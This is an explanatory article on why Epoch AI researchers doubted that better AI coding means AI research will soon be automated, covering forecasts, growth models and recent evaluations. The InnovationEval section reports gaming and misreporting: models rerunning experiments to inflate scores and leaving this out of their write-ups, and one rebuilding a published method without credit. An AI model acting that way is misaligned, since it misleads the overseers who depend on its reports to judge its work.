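# Epoch AI researchers' doubts that better AI coding means AI research will soon be automated

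## What did the Epoch AI researchers claim, and whom were they answering?

AI R&D is the research and engineering companies do to improve their AI systems: designing models, writing training code, running experiments, and deciding what to try next. Many people in the field expect AI systems to take over this work within a few years. Their usual reason is that models already write code well and keep getting better at it, and most of an AI researcher's work involves code. On this view, models will soon do the research that produces better models, those models will do it even faster, and AI will then gain the abilities it still lacks.

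In 2024 and 2025, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett argued that better AI coding does not show that AI research will soon be automated. All three then worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts trends in AI. They expected AI to transform the economy, but doubted that automated research would set off that transformation.

### From code to self-improvement

The best-known statement of the argument they rejected is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and directs the AI Futures Project, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021 that ran only to 2026. He later said he stopped there because in his draft of 2027 the automation loop was taking off and he found it too confusing to continue.

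Much of this dispute has taken place on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel interviewed Alexander and Kokotajlo on the day they released the scenario. In it, coding agents improve modestly through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 become good enough to help with AI research. The scenario measures the effect with an "R&D progress multiplier", the number of months of unaided progress that one month with AI help delivers. As Alexander recalled it, the multiplier for algorithms reaches five by early 2027, so a year at that pace would bring five years' worth of better algorithms. The scenario concentrates on coding, Alexander said, because "coding is what starts the intelligence explosion", meaning a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability. He was less interested in how AI would acquire the last few skills that only people have, because he thought research running ten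 or a hundred times faster would take care of those.

That ordering, research first and everything else afterwards, is the central issue. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu the same month, he argued that nobody needs to automate all remote work, only the part needed for AI to make smarter AI. The process would reinforce itself, he said, because automated researchers would find ways to run AI more cheaply, so more of them could work at once and each experiment would cost less. (Besiroglu guessed that the price of a given capability had fallen perhaps a hundredfold between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4o.) Besiroglu replied that "the logic seems fine" but disagreed about the numbers to put into it.

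Patel's second piece of evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model takes. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that time horizons seemed to be doubling every seven months. At that rate, they would grow from one hour to a working month (about 160 hours) in just over four years, and to a working year (about 2,000 hours) in roughly six and a half. Patel extrapolated that by 2030 models might do tasks that take people a month or a year, and Patel considered coherence over long tasks to be more or less what intelligence is. Erdil answered that METR's tasks were too tidy to stand in for research.

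### The people and where they went

Besiroglu started Epoch with Jaime Sevilla shortly before the release of ChatGPT. He had been at MIT, where he found it hard to expand projects or hire people. He knew Erdil from a chat server for users of Metaculus, a forecasting site. Erdil was then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara. Besiroglu, who was doing graduate research in economics at Cambridge, thought Erdil knew more about economic growth than almost any economist there. Their arguments reflect this background, drawing on the economics of growth and innovation at least as much as on machine learning.

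By the time of the April 2025 interview the two had left Epoch to launch Mechanize, with Barnett as a third founder. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents train, and it began with software development. So people who put full automation two decades off founded a company to bring it about. (Patel is an investor in Mechanize, and disclosed it when publishing the interview.)

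In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was in talks to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. The following month, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the hiring. According to his LinkedIn profile, Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too, and Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize. Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind by late November, when Patel brought him together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

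It is unclear whether Barnett moved as well. The Sina report says Mechanize is carrying on without its founding team, but it does not name Barnett. Welcome to the Jungle's *Senior Software Engineer, Mechanize*, an undated job-board profile written when Besiroglu was still chief executive, lists Barnett as a co-founder and former Epoch staff researcher.

None of the three spoke for Epoch as a whole. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for Epoch's newsletter, Erdil (2025) wrote that most people in AI, "and even many others at Epoch", expected things to happen much sooner than he did. In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett recorded a podcast about their differences. Barnett thought Erdil had the most conservative expectations at Epoch and that he himself might have the most aggressive. They compared their forecasts of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years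 running. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15. They thought Barnett's timeline was, in turn, about three times as long as that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Barnett's predicted dates were far closer to Amodei's than Erdil's were, but he agreed with Erdil about the mechanism. He said AI will have its main effect by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, which he described as something like the standard view at Epoch, and he found the popular image of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre misleading. One can therefore accept most of what follows and still expect large changes within fifteen years.

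### The three claims

Their first claim is that AI research takes many abilities besides writing code. Erdil did not expect such research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. The argument draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A person who wins programming contests is probably a capable engineer in other ways too, but a model's success in them is much weaker evidence of its other engineering abilities.

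Progress in AI also depends on data and on experimental compute, the computing power used to try out ideas rather than for final training runs or serving users. Erdil expected that if the supply of researchers grew a thousandfold while the chips stayed the same, a shortage of experiments would become the limit. He was arguing against the idea of a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so that progress keeps speeding up. Such a loop would raise software efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields.

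How far the loop could run depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so the supply of chips would limit progress even with unlimited automated researchers. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for missing experiments. Much of the later argument is about whether the elasticity for AI research is above or below 1.

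Erdil and his colleagues also thought that automating ordinary work across the economy matters more than automating research alone. They expected a feedback loop that runs through factories, chips and data as well as software. Erdil concluded that AI progress would not speed up greatly until much of the economy had already been automated, which is nearly the reverse of the order in *AI 2027*.

Erdil called his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong" and wrote that if they failed, such a singularity would be about as likely as not. He put the overall chance of a speed-up of this kind within a decade at around 10%. Assuming it is nearly impossible if his arguments hold, those two figures imply that he gave them roughly a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

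### The forecasts

Dates in this debate mean little unless it is clear which event they refer to. The milestone Erdil used most was full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do everything people can do in jobs performed through a computer. When Patel asked about a "drop-in remote worker", Besiroglu said the answer depended on whether that meant most such tasks or all of them. Erdil specified "literally everything".

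| Who and when | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median around 2045 | Patel |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work within ten years | About 30% | Erdil |
| Besiroglu, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Erdil's forecast, less five years or 20% | Patel |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Within the next decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles | About 10% | Erdil |
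| Erdil, November 2026 | "Full automation" | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Before 2029, an intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% | Patel |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same explosion before 2029 | Over 50% | Patel |

For Besiroglu, both ways of adjusting the date give about 2040. Erdil, the best-known sceptic in this group, still gave a 30% chance that AI would do all remote work by 2035. He said that most people in the world would consider a median of twenty years aggressive, and that it looked cautious only beside the one to ten years that the AI field tended to treat as the default.

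These estimates are also uncertain. In the March 2025 podcast, Erdil said "maybe 30 years" for AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely, down from 40 in a dialogue of November 2023. In his essay in late April, he put it at about 20. The wording of the milestone differs slightly, but hardly enough to explain the ten-year drop.

Erdil's 10% and 20% estimates concern different events, so they cannot simply be compared. The earlier estimate covers a decade and requires that compute barely grow. The later one covers about two years, and Patel's summary of it does not mention that condition. A brief speed-up also might not take AI past the best human experts, since three months at ten times the normal pace amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress.

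In the recording, Erdil addressed something closer to his old question. He described a loop that runs on a fixed pool of compute and delivers something like ten years of progress in six months, and he gave it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. That twentyfold speed-up is more demanding than the event in his essay, yet he gave it the same probability or higher over less than a third of the time. He was speaking loosely, but he does seem to have moved some way towards Kokotajlo. His median for full automation also moved from 2045 to 2040. Patel's summary does not limit the 2040 estimate to remote work, and if Erdil meant physical work too, the shift is larger than five years.

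Patel had expected a debate, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on a good deal, including that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that civilisation needed a plan in either case. Erdil thought they differed mainly in how much they believed in the software-only singularity, for which he found the evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo considered it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate the research process in 2027. After that, he expected present weaknesses, such as the large amounts of data models need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

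Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed and its AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. In April 2025 Besiroglu had said that he would substantially change his mind if a model could finish an arbitrary game it had never seen.

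## Why would an AI that codes well not be able to do AI research?

### Why test scores might mislead

In the April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil accepted that AI systems were better at the coding involved in AI research than at the tasks of a random job. But he disputed how much of a researcher's work that coding covered, citing METR's test tasks as examples. In one, a model has to get another model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, as low as possible on a given dataset. In another, it has to restore most of the performance lost when someone scrambled part of a model. METR can only use tasks like these as tests if they are compact and have a clear score. Researchers at AI companies, however, work in very large codebases, often from vague instructions. Besiroglu added that they also have to choose research directions that may produce results only much later. He thought models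 did well on problems that someone had already separated from their messy context.

This matters because an AI system's success on tidy tasks may not predict its success on untidy ones. In people it tends to, which is why companies often hire junior programmers based on their contest results. Besiroglu's counterexample for AI was OpenAI's o3-mini, which in its high-effort setting seemed to be the best model at contest problems but was not the best at helping people write code.

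Moravec's paradox is meant to explain the mismatch, and Besiroglu gave an evolutionary account of it. Advanced language may be 100,000 years old, and chess is far younger, so evolution has had little time to make people good at either. It has had much longer to work on movement and perception, which people manage without noticing the difficulty. On this account, machines should acquire the skills that impress us in a researcher sooner than the ones we take for granted. Erdil mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played *Pokémon Red*. Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have told a player how to get through it.

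Patel objected that long-term planning also separates people from other animals, so if it evolved recently, AI should pick it up soon. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead through language and culture, which let them learn from one another. He thought AI systems with the abilities animals already have might amount to human-level AI. The paradox is therefore hard to use for forecasting, because forecasters must first decide which skills are old, and it is far from obvious whether judgment about research is one of them.

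Besiroglu tried to estimate how long the missing abilities might take. He said that over the previous decade, AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He suggested that coherence over long tasks, independent action and a full grasp of images and sound might still be missing. At that rate, three more abilities would take about nine years, and he expected compute to become harder to scale. The estimate is very rough because it depends on what counts as one ability.

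### What the job consists of

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett used job descriptions to argue that research needs a broad set of skills. O\*NET, a database that breaks American occupations down into tasks, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett guessed that linguistic, logical and mathematical ability would be enough for six of them, including writing journal articles and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only abstract reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. Much of the work needed more than reasoning. They concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research.

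The medical example does not apply well to AI research. Medical scientists handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and operate electron microscopes, and AI researchers do none of this. The remaining "no" answers mostly concern planning and carrying out studies. AI researchers do that too, but Erdil and Barnett based those answers on their own guess that reasoning would not be enough, which is the point in dispute.

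O\*NET is also too coarse to answer this question. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a more detailed list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for operations, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping models available to users.

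Denain, Kwon and Ho used their own judgment to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. They tried to separate out the tasks that require research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it. They warned that the list could fail to capture what matters if AI systems make progress in ways unlike human research. Forecasters can still use the list to ask which parts of the job a test covers when AI scores on that test rise.

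Some AI researchers put more weight on the engineering tests than Erdil did. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch. He showed them tests then under development, including one on debugging code for graphics chips. Six expected AI that could solve such tests to automate AI R&D significantly. Based on how some of them described their work, Owen estimated that such AI might take over half their hours. The other two objected that research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks.

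However, the share of a researcher's hours that AI can take over is an imperfect guide to how much it would speed up research. Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. They considered planning and interpreting results hard to automate, and all eight expected automation over the following five years to be mainly in implementation. If AI did the work that fills half of a researcher's hours and the rest went no faster, the researcher could at most double their output. That would be a large gain, but far less than the tenfold or hundredfold speed-ups in the scenarios Erdil was responding to.

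### Agents with open research questions

Models have since become so good at METR's tasks that their scores are hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, but it did not trust either figure.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives some of the results, taken from MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of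 the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Erdil had criticised METR's tasks for being too tidy, and when METR tried untidier ones, it found the kind of gap he had described.

Models do far better at research that has a clear score. Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this project among several in which agents have beaten expert performance.

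In Epoch's InnovationEval, having a clear score to improve was not enough for AI models to succeed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published one. In the published method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the results.

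On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Its method made training much slower, though, and some of its gain came from repeating runs until the scores looked better. Owen and Bye corrected for both and arrived at 15%, which Sol seems to have achieved by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance in any useful way. (Epoch's longer report puts its gain at 2% of SDPO's.)

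Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would have to check such work carefully, so automation would save less time than it is supposed to.

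Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. However, InnovationEval is a demanding test, because Owen and Bye chose a method that had worked, and many human research projects never produce a method that works. It also covers only one paper so far.

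Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

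The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims without rethinking the approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, produced nearly all the same failures.

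This is close to what Erdil and Besiroglu predicted, although two papers are a small sample and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. The failures matter less if most of the work is raising scores.

The companies' accounts suggest that AI already handles some loosely specified work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its work with Claude. Outsiders cannot easily judge how hard those decisions are. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not mention Sol's part in training Luna in the model's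 81-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks.

### Mathematics as a preview

The sceptics were much less accurate about mathematics. In April 2025 Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. He found this remarkable given how much the models knew, and concluded that they were usually not creative. Patel replied that such models had existed for only six months, but Besiroglu thought that was long enough.

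Eighteen months later, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The conjecture concerns large systems of simple equations. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically.

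The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On first reading, she compared the paper to something written on psychedelics, though she also called its central construction completely new. She then spent weeks studying it with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. She still described the main innovation as "a new code construction" in a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *Podcast about the Topic*. (A code here is a way of representing information with built-in redundancy.) The construction clearly meets Erdil's standard of being slightly interesting to a mathematician. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4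 million lines of Lean.

Besiroglu's version of the objection has held up better. He stressed the ability to find new ways of thinking about a field and to see which directions are worth pursuing. People had posed the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann Hypothesis long before AI proved them. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in autumn 2026 that there was still very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

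Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Ord and largely accepts the point, but draws the opposite conclusion about AI research. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel argued that AI had solved famous problems without the ability Ord described, and that AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can matter more to them than many settled conjectures, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that improve models, even if nobody can explain why they work. Patel also mentions an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models,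 two years earlier. Many already knew about attention, its central mechanism. If AI research often progresses by combining known ideas and trying them persistently, current AI systems may be well suited to it.

Research results may not be checkable in the way proofs are. Cindy Wu has objected that somebody must first define the score. Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI, because models can exploit a badly chosen score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text held out of its training. He also argues that real advances show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, but it also worked for images.

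Patel is right that AI research has many measurable goals, but InnovationEval shows that a measurement can be much less reliable than a proof. Checking a proof in Lean gives the same result every time, whereas training results vary by chance, and Sol and Fable 5 both took advantage of that. Owen and Bye caught the problem by reading transcripts and adjusted the scores. Better automatic checks might catch it too, but they would require more runs. Kirgis and colleagues found some hope for automating the job of judging whole papers, since the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject everything.

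Both camps take video games seriously as a test. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI could play an unfamiliar game, and he suggested one released after the model's training data ended, so that the model could not rely on tutorials or earlier discussion. The model would need to interpret images, remember what had happened and pursue a goal for a long time, much as it would in unfamiliar work. Patel proposes a stricter test that measures how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen, since an AI might finish every game on Steam but need far more practice than a person. Erdil expects AI to be able to finish games more than a decade before full automation, so he evidently does not regard this as the last missing ability.

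## Could automated researchers keep speeding up progress without more compute?

The research group Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI systems learned to do everything an AI researcher does, companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The supply of chips would grow more slowly, because people would have to build factories and data centres. Whether progress would keep speeding up in the meantime depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much researchers can do without more experiments.

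### If research effort were the only input

Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho studied how quickly ideas get harder to find in a 2024 paper, which they summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. If A is software efficiency and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more effort goes into it at once, and it is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

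If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after a finite time, which is why it is called a "singularity". If λ is smaller than β, software keeps improving but at a slowing rate.

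For example, if λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of research. If β is also 0.5, a doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 1.4 times harder, but it also doubles the workforce, so research ends up 1.4 times as fast. If β is instead 1.5, the same doubling makes progress 2.8 times harder, and research slows to about 0.7 times its earlier pace.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, and the threshold for acceleration is an r of 1. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. They estimated an r of about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. Their median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were all above 1, but each relied on a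 single average growth rate, and none differed significantly from 1. Comparable estimates for the American economy as a whole are only about 0.3, so software looks unusually promising.

This is why Erdil and Barnett later wrote that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if effort were the only input. But even the Stockfish estimate does not isolate effort, because it measures research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and those tests use computing power.

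### Adding experiments

Erdil and Barnett thought it was probably wrong to assume that thinking alone could improve software by many orders of magnitude. Researchers also need experiments to find out which ideas work, and Erdil compared researchers with too few experiments to an army with excellent leadership but only 100 soldiers. A shortage of aluminium is easier to work around, because a manufacturer can build aircraft from a worse metal and accept that they burn more fuel.

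The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures where AI research lies between these cases. A common way to combine research effort R with experimental compute K is

research input = (½K^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves give the two inputs equal weight at the start. The table shows how fast research would go, relative to its starting pace, if effort grew while compute stayed fixed. It assumes that the pace is proportional to research input and does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

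| Elasticity | 10 times the effort | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.7, no number of automated researchers could make research go more than about five times as fast. At 0.9 the limit is too high to matter much, and at 1 there is no limit.

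These numbers are only illustrative. Erdil and Barnett took 0.7 from a 2014 study of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing, and they said they knew of no good estimate for AI research. The ceiling limits how fast research can go, but not how much progress it can eventually make. Research that ran at five times its normal speed for two years would still produce ten years' worth of progress, if ideas got no harder to find than they would have over ten years at the normal speed.

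Erdil and Barnett wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software-only singularity fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold. In the example, 1% more effort at the start adds only 0.5% to research input, so growth speeds up only if r is above 2. Once effort has risen tenfold, another 1% adds 0.27%, so r would have to be above about 3.7. The estimates of r for software were much closer to 1.

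Even with an elasticity of 1, a singularity therefore requires r to be above 2 if compute and effort are weighted equally, and higher if compute matters more. Epoch AI later published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives compute about two-thirds of the weight. This weighting cuts the returns to extra researchers by a factor of three, to below 1, even with no ceiling on the pace.

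### How much do experiments matter?

Erdil and his colleagues had only indirect evidence that AI research depends heavily on experimental compute. Software efficiency and experimental compute had both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other areas of software. Besiroglu told Patel that traditional software had improved by roughly 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and that both trends sped up in AI when deep learning arrived. He also said that new algorithms tend to come from companies with many chips and seldom from universities. Many of the most important algorithms made better use of computing power. The transformer, for instance, let developers do more of the computation in parallel.

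Patel doubted that the matching growth rates showed cause and effect. AI companies were also hiring more researchers over the same period, so the trends don't show how much compute and researchers each contributed. Patel also pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute. Erdil replied that this is compatible with his view, because either input can be the bottleneck. A company that wastes its chips can lose to a better-run rival, but that is not evidence of what would happen if research effort grew a thousandfold while compute stayed the same.

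Better software would also ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, as Patel argued, provided that researchers can keep learning from models no more capable than today's. But they may need to test ideas near the scale of the newest models. Greater efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and experiments near that level of capability would still need at least as much compute as before.

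Patel also cited a survey in which Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a thirtieth of their compute. Patel gave two inconsistent versions of their answer, first that they would make a third of their normal progress, then that they would lose only a third of their progress with a tenth of the compute. Either way, they expected to lose much less than the example above implies. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, a thirtieth of the compute leaves about a tenth of the pace.

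However, the survey results don't determine the elasticity. If research would run at a third of its pace with a thirtieth of the compute, that is equally consistent with an elasticity of 1, if compute has about a third of the weight, and an elasticity of 0.7, if compute has only 18%. In the second case, the ceiling is about 50 times the starting pace instead of five. The survey is therefore better evidence that compute has a low weight than that thinking can replace it without limit.

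Erdil also questioned whether researchers could answer for the whole field, because one person with few chips still benefits from what others discover with many. Besiroglu said some companies give their training teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he wished they would publish the results. He thought even those results might not help much, because companies avoid the extremely lopsided mixes that would show how strongly compute and staff depend on each other.

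### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

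They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest models. A unit of compute had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that an experiment at that scale had become more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without such experiments. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

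The answer depends on how large useful experiments have to be. Whitfill and Wu did not know which version was right, and their data are weak, with only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run stays constant. They warned that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the real share had changed much.

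Whitfill and Wu showed theoretically that if the elasticity is below 1, software progress on fixed chips can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes ways to get better data, such as randomly assigning researchers compute budgets and studying how innovations perform at different scales. Economists were still working without such data in autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves that bottleneck out of its model but cites Whitfill and Wu on why it might matter.

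### Anthropic's progress in 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staffing, training compute and unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

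METR thought the true figure could plausibly be between about 1.3 and 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

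Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to Erdil's argument.

If the finding is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better software and more training compute, so if only the software part has sped up, it must be advancing perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Assuming an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labour and experimental compute, Cotra calculates that researchers need to work four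 to nine times as fast. She raises this to around ten because ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

Cotra assumes an elasticity in this calculation without testing it. With an elasticity of 0.7, the same two- to threefold speed-up in software would require roughly 5 to 26 times the labour. Both software speed-ups are below the fivefold ceiling in that example, so even a confirmed doubling of overall progress would not rule out such a ceiling.

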